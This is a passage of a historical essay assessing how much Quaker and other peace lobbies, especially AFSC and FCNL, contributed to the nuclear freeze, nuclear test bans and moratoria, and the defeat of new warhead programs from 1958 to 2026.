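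Forsberg then drafted the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which the three religious groups and her own small institute published together in April 1980. The four-page document ended by asking readers to take the proposal to town councils, school boards and garden clubs. The publishers asked 40 or 50 national peace groups to reprint it or mail it to their chapters. Forsberg said in a 1987 interview that they distributed several hundred thousand copies by December (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987*). *Speak Truth to Power* had a far smaller circulation, but it was a much longer text to read, print and mail.

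Some AFSC staff hesitated to support a freeze because it would not abolish nuclear weapons or remove the danger of war. One member of the New England peace staff remembers a "soul-searching discussion" before they decided to support it as a first step. His account, AFSC's *How AFSC Lit the Fire Under the Freeze*, makes large claims, but it is useful for learning what the local offices did.

The founders began to lose control within months. Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, had drawn up a plan for 1980 to 1984 in which the campaign would win over peace groups, major interest groups and then the wider public before entering electoral politics. But supporters in western Massachusetts put a freeze resolution on the ballot in November 1980. According to AFSC, the organizers were Frances Crowe of its office there and Randy Kehler, who had organized referendums against nuclear power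 plants. Wittner, however, says that enthusiasts "jumped the gun", to the dismay of the movement's leaders, and that Crowe, Kehler and others then worked for the resolution because they didn't want to lose the first vote. The freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it, which gave the campaign its best early publicity.

AFSC's local staff were probably its most important contribution. David McCauley, its program coordinator in Vermont, promised colleagues that 15 towns would vote for the freeze in 1981, and 17 did. The campaign there included a walk from Washington, Vermont, to Moscow, Vermont. Activists also needed answers for skeptical neighbors. *Questions and Answers on the Soviet Threat and National Security* (1981), from AFSC's disarmament program, addressed objections such as the concern that the Soviets could strike first and take over if the United States had no strong deterrent.

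In March 1981 the movement held its first national conference, at Georgetown University in Washington. Its leaders chose Kehler as coordinator, turned down offers from East Coast peace groups to house the campaign, and put its headquarters in St. Louis, where it would look less like a project of the usual activists. AFSC, based in Philadelphia, could no longer direct the campaign. AFSC says its state coordinators remained important in New England into 1982. But by then, Forsberg said, people who had never been activists were doing much of the work, and Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Edward Markey were taking the proposal to Congress.

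AFSC's account of this later period isn't always reliable. AFSC says 177 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze in 1982, while Wittner counts 159 out of 180. AFSC also lists Mikhail Gorbachev's calls for disarmament among the things that led Kennedy and Markey to act, but they introduced their resolution in 1982, and Gorbachev didn't come to power until 1985.

The American Friends Service Committee was one of four publishers of Forsberg's four-page text, so "lit the fire" overstates its role. Forsberg thought that several developments had made a movement possible by 1980, including the failure of a weak arms treaty in the Senate and a new generation of weapons designed for fighting a nuclear war. Another group could have printed the text, but it would have been harder to find one with paid peace workers already living in western Massachusetts and Vermont.

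### A "movement halfway house"?

In *The Origins of the Civil Rights Movement* (1984), the sociologist Aldon Morris called institutions that do this kind of work "movement halfway houses". According to Oliver's summary in *lecture/reading notes for Social Movements classes* (2014), they are isolated from the larger society and have resources and a history of activism, but lack broad support or a visible platform. They can offer training, contacts and knowledge of tactics to a movement.

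Morris's main example is the Highlander Folk School in Tennessee. Rosa Parks attended a ten-day session there before she refused to give up her bus seat in Montgomery in 1955. Chase (2019) recounts that when an interviewer later asked what part Highlander had played in her decision, she answered "Everything". Highlander also trained teachers for "citizenship schools", which spread across the South. It didn't want to administer the schools, so it handed them to Martin Luther King's organization, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference. Meacham wanted AFSC to let go of its local groups in much the same way.

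AFSC was most like Highlander when it taught people tactics. AFSC says it played "a key role" in teaching nonviolent resistance in the mid-1970s to the Clamshell Alliance, which opposed the Seabrook nuclear power plant in New Hampshire. The Fellowship of Reconciliation, which published the freeze call with AFSC, is another of Morris's examples of a halfway house. It began teaching nonviolence to King and others after the Montgomery bus boycott was already under way, so a halfway house can help a movement it didn't start.

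In other ways the term fits AFSC poorly. AFSC was not isolated. It had a Nobel Peace Prize and offices around the country, and by 1954 most of its donations came from people who weren't Quakers. A group without a visible platform would also have had trouble getting a president-elect to cross the street. Highlander's founder, Myles Horton, believed oppressed people already knew the answers to their problems, and his school trained them to lead in their own communities. AFSC's employees often did the leading themselves, as Provance did against the B-1 and McCauley did in Vermont.

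In Morris's account, the civil rights movement grew out of an organized mass base in Black churches, and halfway houses added skills to it. The biggest difference is that AFSC had no such base among Quakers. About 90 percent of eligible Quakers had served in the American armed forces during the Second World War, and when New York Quakers surveyed their local meetings in 1961, only a few were taking part in peace vigils. AFSC had to find large numbers of supporters elsewhere, among newspaper readers who answered SANE's advertisements and Vermonters who went to town meetings.

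## Nuclear test bans from 1957 to 2026

SANE's first cause, in 1957, was ending nuclear tests, and FCNL still asks Congress not to fund them. Supporters of a ban won a treaty in 1963 and a moratorium in 1992, but lost the fight for a second treaty in 1999. Quakers took part from the beginning, though those who drew the most attention were sailors rather than lobbyists.

### Two boats in the Pacific

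In early 1958 Albert Bigelow, a former naval commander who had become a Quaker, left California in a 30-foot sailing boat called the *Golden Rule*. He and three crewmen planned to sail to Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll where the United States was about to test hydrogen bombs. Bigelow had earlier tried and failed to deliver an AFSC petition against testing to the White House. The voyage was organized by the Committee for Nonviolent Action, which Lawrence Scott had helped to start after leaving AFSC, and not by AFSC or FCNL.

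While the boat was at sea, the government barred American citizens from the test area. A court in Honolulu then ordered the crew to stay in port. They sailed anyway and went to jail for 60 days. Earle Reynolds, an anthropologist who had studied the effects of radiation on children in Hiroshima, was in Honolulu with his family and followed the case. That July he sailed his yacht, the *Phoenix*, into the test area, and the authorities arrested him too.

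The protest voyages of 1958 did not stop the American tests in the Pacific. President Eisenhower suspended testing that autumn, but the Soviet Union had announced a halt in March, and experts from both sides had just agreed in Geneva that a network of monitoring stations could detect most explosions. The voyages probably added to public unease without changing when the suspension came. Their clearest effect was on other activists. In 1971 a Vancouver group that included several Quakers borrowed the idea of sailing to a test site to protest against an American test in Alaska, and the group became Greenpeace.

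### The treaty of 1963

The pause in testing lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) reports that the two countries then carried out more tests in 16 months than in the previous 16 years. Radioactive fallout reached cows' milk, and worried parents sent in their children's baby teeth so scientists could measure the strontium-90 in them.

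Women Strike for Peace grew out of this alarm. On November 1, 1961, an estimated 50,000 women in 60 cities stopped work or housework for a day, though the movement's historian, Amy Swerdlow, couldn't verify the number. Many of the organizers belonged to SANE and thought its male leaders were too slow. The women picketed, called for milk boycotts, visited members of Congress constantly and sent 50 women to the disarmament talks in Geneva. In December 1962 the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned 14 of them to testify. Women from the movement brought their children to the hearings and gave the witnesses roses, and the hearings made the committee look bad.

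By then the Cuban missile crisis had given both governments a reason to seek an agreement. Norman Cousins, SANE's co-founder, carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and Wittner's *Looking Back* calls his part in the treaty "critical". The two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5, 1963. It banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests because the governments could not agree on inspections. Another reason, as Burr and Montford (2003) point out in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, was that Eisenhower and Kennedy had both been under pressure to keep testing.

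Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate. Robert Wilson, the physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, told its members in the summer of 1963 that about thirty senators were doubtful and waiting to hear from constituents. He asked the scientists to talk to local ministers and get congregations to write. So people outside the churches thought churches could move votes, but they were thinking of denominations far larger than the Quakers. The president of the National Council of Churches, whose churches had tens of millions of members, supported ratification on moral as well as security grounds, according to Christianity Today's *Test Ban*.

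FCNL also wanted the treaty. Its usual tools were testimony and visits to senators' offices, and it had to compete for influence with the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The physicist Edward Teller called the signing a mistake, but the chiefs were willing to support it. Time reported that the Marine commandant, David Shoup, told senators he had favored the agreement before negotiators initialed it. Curtis LeMay of the Air Force thought he would have opposed it but was willing to go along. Kennedy had reassured the chiefs by promising a vigorous program of underground tests. Senators who worried about looking weak could cite the chiefs' support, and a pacifist lobby couldn't offer them similar protection.

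The Senate consented on September 24 by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than the treaty needed. With that margin, no small lobby can plausibly claim to have decided the vote, and FCNL doesn't claim to have done so. The list of milestones it published in 2016 omits the treaty, though it includes the Peace Corps and an environmental award to FCNL's building.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought outsiders had mattered earlier, in persuading Kennedy. According to Robinson, he gave the credit "not to the arms controllers inside government" but to Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Linus Pauling, the chemist who had organized scientists against testing. Wiesner was in a position to know, and he could have claimed the credit himself. But the remark comes from a 1970 *Science* article about protest at his university, published seven years after the event, and it explains Kennedy's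 decision, not the Senate's.

Wiesner named no Quaker organization. If he was right, AFSC deserves some indirect credit for the treaty, because its former head helped found SANE and its staff supported the group. FCNL has no such claim. The three he named all reached millions of people who had never thought about arms control, through newspaper advertisements, a Nobel laureate's fame and the fear of contaminated milk. That fear had limits as a political force. The treaty removed most of the fallout, but the United States exploded more nuclear weapons underground after 1963 than it had exploded in all the years before.

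### Seven years to a moratorium

Testing became a mass issue again in the 1980s. The House passed a nuclear freeze resolution in 1983, but it was nonbinding and heavily qualified. Activists settled on a test ban as a concrete first step. *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (Cortright, 2025) gives the fullest account of what followed. Cortright directed SANE when the campaign began, so he has reason to think well of it, but the votes are public record.

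Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing on August 6, 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. SANE and the freeze campaign collected more than a million signatures in three months for a halt to testing by both countries. In 1986 activists formed American Peace Test to organize civil disobedience at the Nevada test site. Thousands of people came to the site, where Scott's small group had trespassed in 1957.

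The same year, the House voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for tests above one kiloton, a small fraction of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate refused, and refused again when the House passed similar measures in 1987 and 1988. Gorbachev had meanwhile given in to his own military and resumed testing. The administration of George H. W. Bush was no more willing to accept a test ban than Ronald Reagan's had been. In March 1990 James Baker, the secretary of state, wrote to a coalition of test ban groups that the United States was "firmly" opposed, according to the collection *Quotable Quotes on the Comprehensive Test Ban*.

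Events in the Soviet Union did more to break the deadlock than anything in Washington. In February 1989 an underground test in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive gas, and protests closed the site. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) reports that the Soviets managed only one more test, in the Arctic in October 1990. Gorbachev declared a new moratorium a year later, and Boris Yeltsin extended it. By 1992 Americans who wanted to keep testing could no longer argue that a rival was testing too.

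### The bargain of August 1992

Mike Kopetski, an Oregon Democrat who had joined the Nevada protests, helped lead the effort in the House for a one-year halt, which the House passed easily. The main objection in the Senate was safety. On August 3, Bennett Johnston of Louisiana argued that most American warheads lacked modern safety features and that installing them required tests. The Congressional Record's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (1992) includes the list he presented of 32 accidents with nuclear weapons. Because of these safety concerns, his committee had rewritten the House's moratorium to let the president test for safety at any time.

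Mark Hatfield, the Oregon Republican, offered a compromise with George Mitchell, the Democratic leader, and James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat with a hawkish reputation. Their amendment worked in stages:

- No tests before July 1, 1993.
- After that, up to five a year and 15 in all, and only after the president had sent Congress a plan for a worldwide ban by September 30, 1996.
- Of each year's five, one could check a weapon's reliability and one could be British. The rest had to be of warheads that had received a new safety feature.
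- No tests at all after September 30, 1996.

This answered Johnston while conceding very little. Anyone who wanted a safety test first had to want the safety feature. Thomas Graham, then the top lawyer at the government's arms control agency, writes in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium* that the new devices would have cost about $6 billion and that the military had no interest in buying them.

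Early drafts allowed American testing to resume if Russia tested. At the White House's request, the sponsors changed "Russia" to "another nation", a concession that mattered later. Administration officials hoped that China would test.

The Senate approved the amendment by 68 votes to 26. Democrats held 57 seats, so at least 11 Republicans voted for it. Bush threatened a veto, but the sponsors had attached the measure to the bill that funded the superconducting supercollider, a large physics project in Texas, and a presidential election was a month away. He signed the bill on October 2.

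Some campaigners were not satisfied. The Western Shoshone called a protest at the Nevada site, on land they regard as theirs, and police arrested more than 500 people there nine days after the signing. In *A Step Toward a Test Ban*, Rice (1992) warned that testing could resume the next summer at almost the old rate.

### Looking for FCNL in 1992

FCNL's claim to a part in the 1992 moratorium rests on David Culp, its longtime nuclear weapons lobbyist. A tribute on FCNL's website lists the moratorium among the campaigns in which he was "instrumental", but the list covers his whole career. FCNL's *David Marshall Culp Jr. In Memoriam* says that he moved to Washington in the late 1980s and led FCNL's work against new weapons for "more than 15 years" before his death in February 2017, which would put him at FCNL from around 2001. An obituary in Friends Journal can be read as placing him there from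 the time he moved to Washington, but it closely follows the wording of FCNL's notice and may have run two sentences together. Culp may well have been instrumental in the 1992 moratorium while working for somebody else.

The 2016 list of milestones also omits the moratorium. Cortright says that "disarmament and religious groups" mobilized constituents across the country before the House vote, but he doesn't name the religious groups. FCNL was almost certainly among them, since it had the mailing list and worked on the issue.

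The best argument that FCNL played a larger role is its relationship with Hatfield, the bill's chief sponsor. He was the senator who telephoned FCNL's Edward Snyder for advice. He had listened to the lobby for twenty years, and it may have influenced him in ways that left no record. But Hatfield had walked through Hiroshima as a young naval officer a month after the bomb fell, and he had sponsored the freeze resolution in the Senate a decade before the bill, so he needed little persuading. Snyder had also retired by 1992.

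Other people's work is easier to identify. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Original Bomb Designers Challenge Bush Policy on Nuclear Testing* (1992) announced, six days before the Senate debate, that six physicists from the wartime bomb project were calling for a moratorium. Ray Kidder, a retired weapons designer from the Livermore laboratory, had rebutted the laboratories' case for testing in reports for sympathetic members of Congress. Christopher Paine, who later ran the nuclear program at an environmental group, had spent five years on the issue as an aide to Senator Edward Kennedy, according to an interview by Hughes. On the opposing side, a British minister told Parliament that the embassy in Washington had written to all three sponsors that August (Hansard, 1992).

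A bomb designer who thinks testing is unnecessary is more persuasive to a wavering senator than a pacifist who thinks it is wrong, and answering the safety objection required that kind of expert. Constituent pressure helped keep proposals to limit testing under consideration between 1986 and 1992, when they failed in the Senate year after year. The sociologist David Meyer credits antinuclear campaigns with helping to bring about limits on testing. That seems right for the movement as a whole, but it doesn't show how much any one lobby contributed.

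### The decision that officials made

The moratorium nearly ended after nine months. By Graham's account, every national security agency in Bill Clinton's new administration wanted to carry out the 15 permitted tests. Graham had become acting head of the arms control agency only because his superiors had resigned when Bush left office, and he was almost alone in arguing against the tests. He said they had no real purpose and would wreck the effort to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995.

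Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, changed the outcome. She surprised her staff by refusing to approve the tests until she had studied them. She held a meeting that included outsiders, among them Kidder and the physicist von Hippel, who both doubted the technical case for the tests. Von Hippel isn't sure why he was invited. Daniel Ellsberg, the antinuclear activist who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, may have passed one of von Hippel's memos to incoming officials. O'Leary took Graham's side, and Clinton extended the moratorium on July 3, 1993.

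Graham and von Hippel each naturally treat the meetings they attended as important, but they agree about O'Leary, and neither mentions a church. In early September, intelligence reports showed that China was about to test. The clause about "another nation" gave Clinton a way out of the moratorium, but his cabinet chose not to use it. "Our policy should not be determined by what some people in Beijing do," said Les Aspin, the defense secretary, who had wanted the tests a few months earlier. China tested on October 5, and the American moratorium stayed in place.

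Von Hippel recalls the director of one of the laboratories telling O'Leary, in effect, that the laboratories could accept a ban if they got as much money for not testing as they had got for testing. The White House set a floor of $3.6 billion a year for the weapons program, and the laboratories built giant lasers and supercomputers to study warheads without exploding them. By 2019, the program cost more, adjusted for inflation, than it had during the Cold War, although the number of operational weapons had fallen by about 80 percent.

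In a 2025 article by Shawn Adams, one of its program assistants, FCNL uses the laboratories' work as an argument against testing and urges the government to "continue to invest in stockpile stewardship", meaning the upkeep of the warheads. This is an extreme form of the compromise over partial measures, because a pacifist lobby that wants to abolish nuclear weapons is recommending money to keep them reliable. The argument may be the best one available in Congress, but it will be awkward for anyone trying to cut the weapons budget.

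### The defeat of 1999

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, in September 1996. The Senate rejected it on October 13, 1999, by 51 votes to 48, so it fell short of a majority as well as the two-thirds it needed. Fifty of the 54 Republicans and one independent voted against it.

In 1992 a law against testing had won 68 votes in the Senate, enough to approve a treaty. But Republicans had taken control of the Senate in the 1994 elections, Hatfield and Exon had retired, and the remaining Republicans agreed with the peace churches much less than their predecessors had. One of the four Republicans who voted for the treaty was Gordon Smith of Oregon, Hatfield's successor, who had seldom voted as the MCC office wanted. His vote suggests that a lobby shouldn't stop visiting a senator just because of a low score on its voting record.

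The opponents were also better prepared. Jon Kyl of Arizona quietly asked fellow Republicans to commit in advance to voting no, and he needed only 34 votes to block the treaty. Supporters had spent two years demanding a vote, treating the Republican leaders' refusal to hold one as the main obstacle. At the end of September Trent Lott, the majority leader, suddenly offered a vote within two weeks, and Democrats accepted. After the Democrats discovered how few votes they had, 62 senators signed a letter asking for a postponement, but a handful of Kyl's allies could prevent it.

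Von Hippel is right that the timetable was too short for supporters to mobilize public opinion, but more time might not have helped. Polls already showed large majorities for the treaty, and most people who favor a test ban don't choose their senator because of it. The supporters' worse mistake was pressing for a vote before counting how many senators supported the treaty. A small Washington lobby can do that count well, and Culp's list of undecided senators was later one of FCNL's most useful contributions on another treaty.

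FCNL's list of milestones covers successes, so it leaves out 1999. That makes it hard to tell whether the church lobbies shared the general misjudgment or privately doubted it. They could not have changed the Senate's membership, the two-thirds rule, or the substance of the objections. Opponents doubted that the laboratories could maintain warheads without testing, that monitors could catch small secret tests, and that the treaty would stop other countries from getting the bomb. In a later review, the National Academy of Sciences found against them on the technical questions and concluded that the treaty's benefits far outweighed anything a country could gain by cheating with very small tests.

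### The call to test again

The United States has kept to its moratorium on nuclear testing, but mostly as a matter of policy. As a concession to the Bush White House, the 1992 law let testing resume if another nation tested after September 1996. India and Pakistan did so in May 1998, which lifted the law's prohibition.

Opponents of the ban have occasionally challenged the arrangement. In 2020 Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas proposed $10 million to shorten the time needed to prepare a test, and every Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee voted for it. Congress left the money out of the final bill. FCNL describes the proposal and its defeat in the 2025 article but does not claim credit for the outcome.

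On October 29, 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries (Arms Control Association, *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks*, 2025). It was not clear what he meant. No country except North Korea had openly exploded a nuclear weapon since 1998. Four days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the planned tests in an interview as "non-critical explosions" (Arms Control Association, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*, 2025), which are experiments without a nuclear blast. Russian President Vladimir Putin nevertheless ordered his officials to draw up plans for Russian tests.

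Members of Congress responded within weeks. Dina Titus, a Las Vegas Democrat, introduced the RESTRAIN Act to prohibit explosive tests, and Edward Markey, who had led the House effort in 1986, introduced a similar bill in the Senate. A group of senators reminded Trump that the heads of the weapons laboratories had repeatedly found no need to test, including under his own administration (Senator Hirono's office, *Hirono, Colleagues Demand Trump Administration Reverse Course on Nuclear Weapons Testing*). House members sent a separate letter on November 21, published by the office of Representative Susie Lee (2025), another Nevada Democrat.

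Nevada may be a bigger obstacle to renewed testing than any national lobby. According to the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability (ANA (2025)), a network of groups from communities near weapons sites, the state's legislature voted unanimously earlier in 2025 for a resolution supporting the moratorium, and cited a figure of more than 72 percent of Nevada voters against underground tests. The vote must have included Republicans, whom the national campaign has found hard to recruit.

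The religious response was quick but mostly familiar. ResourceUMC's *Action Alert* asked United Methodists to support the Titus and Markey bills. It also advised readers to assume, until Trump clarified his announcement, that it meant a return to atmospheric tests. That was a poor reading, since the 1963 treaty still forbids such tests and no official had proposed any. Veterans of the 1980s campaigns wrote in Sojourners, a Christian magazine, that they were dismayed to see their gains reversed, and proposed renewed activism. FCNL's *Eliminating Nuclear Weapons* backs legislation to block funding for tests. Before Trump's announcement, FCNL had joined 15 other religious groups in defending arms control negotiations. The response does not yet resemble the petition of 1985 or the crowds in Nevada.

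A year after the announcement, the United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion. Cortright estimates that preparing one takes 18 months or more, and Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association says at least 36. The government has also been investing in alternatives. Nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), reprinting a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a fusion plant under construction in Albuquerque that would expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast. The developers expect it to open by the end of the decade.

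The debate over testing now centers on China. On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that American officials suspect China of testing in secret by a method that muffles the shock. Better detection would weaken one of the main objections to the test ban in 1999, but proof that China was cheating would strengthen the case for testing. A week after the Nevada explosion, Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites.

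The treaty has 187 signatories but is no closer to taking effect. The United States and China are among the states that must still ratify it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In May, *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by nongovernmental groups published by the Arms Control Association, warned that nobody could take the moratorium for granted. Short-notice inspections, which might settle the suspicions about China, can't begin until the treaty is in force.

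Some supporters of testing have reasons other than Johnston's worry about old warheads. *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, called for new nuclear tests to find out how well modern technology would withstand the explosions. Certifying warheads with supercomputers would not obviously provide that information. If a president accepted Luckey's argument, Congress's surest way to stop the tests would be a provision in a spending bill, as in 1992.

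## Votes on new warheads, New START and the Iran nuclear deal

For most of this century, FCNL's nuclear lobbying was largely the work of David Culp, who died in February 2017. FCNL says that he and his program assistant were two of only four registered lobbyists on nuclear weapons on Capitol Hill. That figure can't include people working for the companies that build missiles and bombers, and it is low even for the disarmament side, where four organizations, including FCNL, lobbied against one type of warhead in 2004 and 2005. But federal law requires people to register only if they spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying, so a scholar or retired general who visits Congress now and then doesn't count. Even if the true number was six or seven, very few people lobbied for disarmament for a living.

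### What one specialist can do

A new warhead usually reaches Congress as a line in a long budget request. A specialist notices the line, knows which subcommittee aides will decide what happens to it, and tells larger groups when to write and to whom. Culp also founded FCNL's Nuclear Calendar, which lists coming events and has about 14,000 subscribers. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *David Culp*, his office was across the street from that of Senator Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican who looked after the budgets of the two weapons laboratories in his state.

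FCNL calls Culp "instrumental" in successes that include the cancellation of four weapons, four factories or laboratories, and one large non-nuclear test explosion. Some of these cancellations had other obvious causes. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores of warheads, stopped production in 1989 because of what Mother Jones' *Failure to Launch* describes as major safety lapses and leaks. The first President Bush cancelled a short-range nuclear missile, the SRAM-T, in September 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart. Culp may have worked on both, but both would have happened without him, and he had probably not yet joined FCNL.

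Four of the other cancellations went through the same House subcommittee between 2004 and 2007: the "bunker buster", low-yield "mini-nukes", a factory called the Modern Pit Facility, and the Reliable Replacement Warhead. These four are a better test of the list because Culp was at FCNL by then and outsiders wrote a good deal about why the programs failed.

### The bunker buster

The Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator was a plan to put an existing bomb, the B83, in a very hard case so that it would burrow a few meters into rock before exploding. An explosion at that depth sends much more of its energy into the ground than one at the surface, so it can destroy the same bunker with a fifteenth to a twenty-fifth of the explosive power. But no bomb can go deep enough to trap the fallout. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2005 that an attack near a city could kill or injure from thousands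 to more than a million people.

George W. Bush's administration first asked for money in 2002, for the fiscal year that began that October. The sums below come from *Bunker Busters*, a Congressional Research Service report.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Congress provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | $15.0 million | $15.0 million |
| 2004 | $15.0 million | $7.5 million |
| 2005 | $27.6 million | nothing |
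| 2006 | $8.5 million | nothing |
| 2007 | nothing | nothing |

The first year went smoothly for the administration, although it spent only $6.1 million because a Pentagon report was late. In 2003 opponents tried and failed to cut off the money on the House and Senate floors. House appropriators had proposed $5 million and Senate appropriators $15 million, and they settled on half the request. Congress also barred the Energy Department from beginning engineering work on the weapon without specific permission. Culp told Sojourners that the cuts showed how frustrated many members of both parties were with the nuclear weapons programs.

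Early in 2004 the administration's new budget request made its case much harder to argue. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, had called the project "a study" and "nothing more and nothing less," but the request showed $484.7 million for it over five years, including money for engineering and the start of production planning. Officials said the later sums were placeholders required by law. Even Domenici, who supported the study, complained that "nobody on this committee is voting to do this."

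Opponents still lost the floor votes. In May the House voted 214 to 204 against an amendment to move the money to conventional weapons, and in June the Senate voted 55 to 42 against a ban on spending. Between those votes, David Hobson, an Ohio Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds warheads, left the bunker buster out of his bill. Nobody on the House floor tried to put it back, and the bill passed 370 to 16. In November Domenici accepted the cut. He acknowledged to a reporter that he had received money for projects at the New Mexico laboratories in return.

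Rumsfeld asked the Energy Department in January 2005 to request funding again. The new request was for only $4 million, plus $4.5 million for the Air Force to study fitting the bomb to an aircraft. Hobson left it out once more. The Senate kept the $4 million, voting 53 to 43 against an amendment to remove it, so the two chambers had to negotiate. On October 25 Domenici announced that the administration had dropped its request. Boese points out in *Congress Cuts Nuclear Bunker Buster Again* that the statement Domenici had received was less clear, because the nuclear agency had offered to rename the program on the grounds that the research would also be useful for conventional weapons. Congress gave the Pentagon $4 million for a conventional study instead, and the agency closed the nuclear project a few months later. Congress had provided $22.5 million in all for a program that might have cost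 half a billion dollars before production began.

### Hobson and the lobbies

Government Executive's *Forward Observer* (2006) says that Hobson "single-handedly killed" the nuclear bunker buster. Daryl Kimball's *Congress Cuts Nuclear Bunker-Buster* (2005) gives him "much of the credit" and also mentions public interest groups, former military officers and former weapons designers. Kimball runs the Arms Control Association, which had campaigned against the weapon, so he had an incentive to give campaigners more credit than he did. History News Network's *Why Bush Abandoned the Plan for New Nukes* gives the lobbies more credit. It lists FCNL, the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Council for a Livable World and Peace Action among the groups that "worked hard to defeat it", but says it is unclear why the administration finally backed down.

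Hobson's own explanation had little to do with pacifists. He thought the physics didn't work and that the weapon would give other countries a reason to build their own. He had four military bases in his district and told Rumsfeld, "I'm more of a hawk than you." When he visited the military command in charge of nuclear war, nobody brought the weapon up. He was also angry at how the administration had treated him. In December 2003, after he had agreed to fund limited research, the administration's nuclear chief told the laboratories that they were "free to explore a range of technical options". "I'd been had," Hobson said. A year later, one of his aides found that a laboratory was still building a concrete wall for a crash test after Congress had cut off the money. Mother Jones' long account of the dispute doesn't mention FCNL.

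The votes support Hobson's claim to most of the credit. The Senate adopted the limit on engineering work in 2003, but every floor amendment to cut or bar the money failed, and the Senate opponents gained only one vote between 2004 and 2005. The bomb was stopped in Hobson's subcommittee and then in private negotiations, where he had things to trade as chairman and Culp, a Quaker lobbyist, did not. If Hobson had shared Domenici's views, Culp would probably have lost.

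The lost votes may still have helped Hobson. In March 2005 Rumsfeld told him over breakfast at the Pentagon that the administration would get the weapon one way or another. Hobson dared him to take it to a vote. "I'll beat you," he said. "Because one thing I do know how to do is count votes." He had some reason for confidence, because 204 House members had already voted against the weapon and six more would have been enough to win. Culp and his allies had helped gather those votes, though most came from Democrats who disliked the bomb anyway. An outside campaign also kept scientists' objections in front of Congress for three years, which made it easier for a Republican to oppose his own party's president. These efforts contributed to the outcome, but the word "instrumental" considerably overstates their role.

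FCNL lists mini-nukes as a separate success, although Hobson removed them in the same bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Checks and Balances*, appropriators refused $9 million that year for "advanced concepts", which included low-yield warheads. Hobson also led the opposition to the Modern Pit Facility, a plant that the administration had wanted to be capable of making up to 450 plutonium cores a year. When he first told officials that this was too many, they agreed to lower the number without arguing, which alarmed him more than an argument would have.

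### The replacement warhead

Hobson, the lobbies' most valuable ally against another warhead, came up with the idea for the Reliable Replacement Warhead himself. In 2004 he moved the $9 million meant for advanced concepts into designing warheads that would be safer and last longer, with no new military uses and no underground tests. He expected the government to keep fewer spares once it trusted the new warheads. Congress raised the funding to $25 million the next year.

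The program soon grew beyond what Hobson had intended. Officials gave it 11 aims, and the Congressional Research Service counted 20. The administration never told him how many warheads it wanted, of what kind, or at what cost. Democrats won the House in November 2006, and Pete Visclosky of Indiana replaced Hobson as chairman of the House subcommittee. In April 2007 a panel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science found that the old warheads might last longer than the administration had said. In May the subcommittee cut the program's funding to zero. That summer three cabinet secretaries warned that delay might force the country to resume nuclear tests, and Hobson joined Visclosky in calling the threat "irresponsible". Congress provided nothing for the warhead in the final bill, and the Obama administration dropped it in 2009.

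FCNL opposed the program and counts its end as one of Culp's successes. The case that his lobbying made a difference is somewhat stronger here than on the bunker buster, because Hobson began as the program's champion and opponents had to change minds. But an election also replaced the chairman, and the technical argument was answered by a report that a lobbyist could distribute but only scientists could write.

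### New START and the list of undecided senators

Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitri Medvedev, signed New START in Prague in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, down from 2,200, and provided for inspections. In September the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 14 votes to 4. The Council for a Livable World told its supporters that the treaty would need at least eight Republican votes in the full Senate, and that only four were assured so far.

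FCNL says that constituents, senators and the White House based much of their work on Culp's list of undecided senators. Such a list keeps a small movement from wasting effort. A Quaker in Vermont has no reason to write to senators who already support the treaty, but ten letters from church members in Tennessee might help. The list can help supportive senators decide which colleagues to approach and a president decide whom to call. An outsider's count may also correct the White House's own, because a senator bargaining with the president has reason to sound more doubtful to him than to constituents.

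The claim about the White House comes only from FCNL's obituary of Culp, but it is plausible. *Statement from the Nuclear Threat Initiative*, a tribute from a large nuclear security organization, says he "helped guide" several legislative wins and singles out New START. But the White House and Democratic leaders in the Senate had their own staff for counting votes, so Culp's list was probably one of several. Supporters of the test ban treaty had pressed for a vote in 1999 without such a count.

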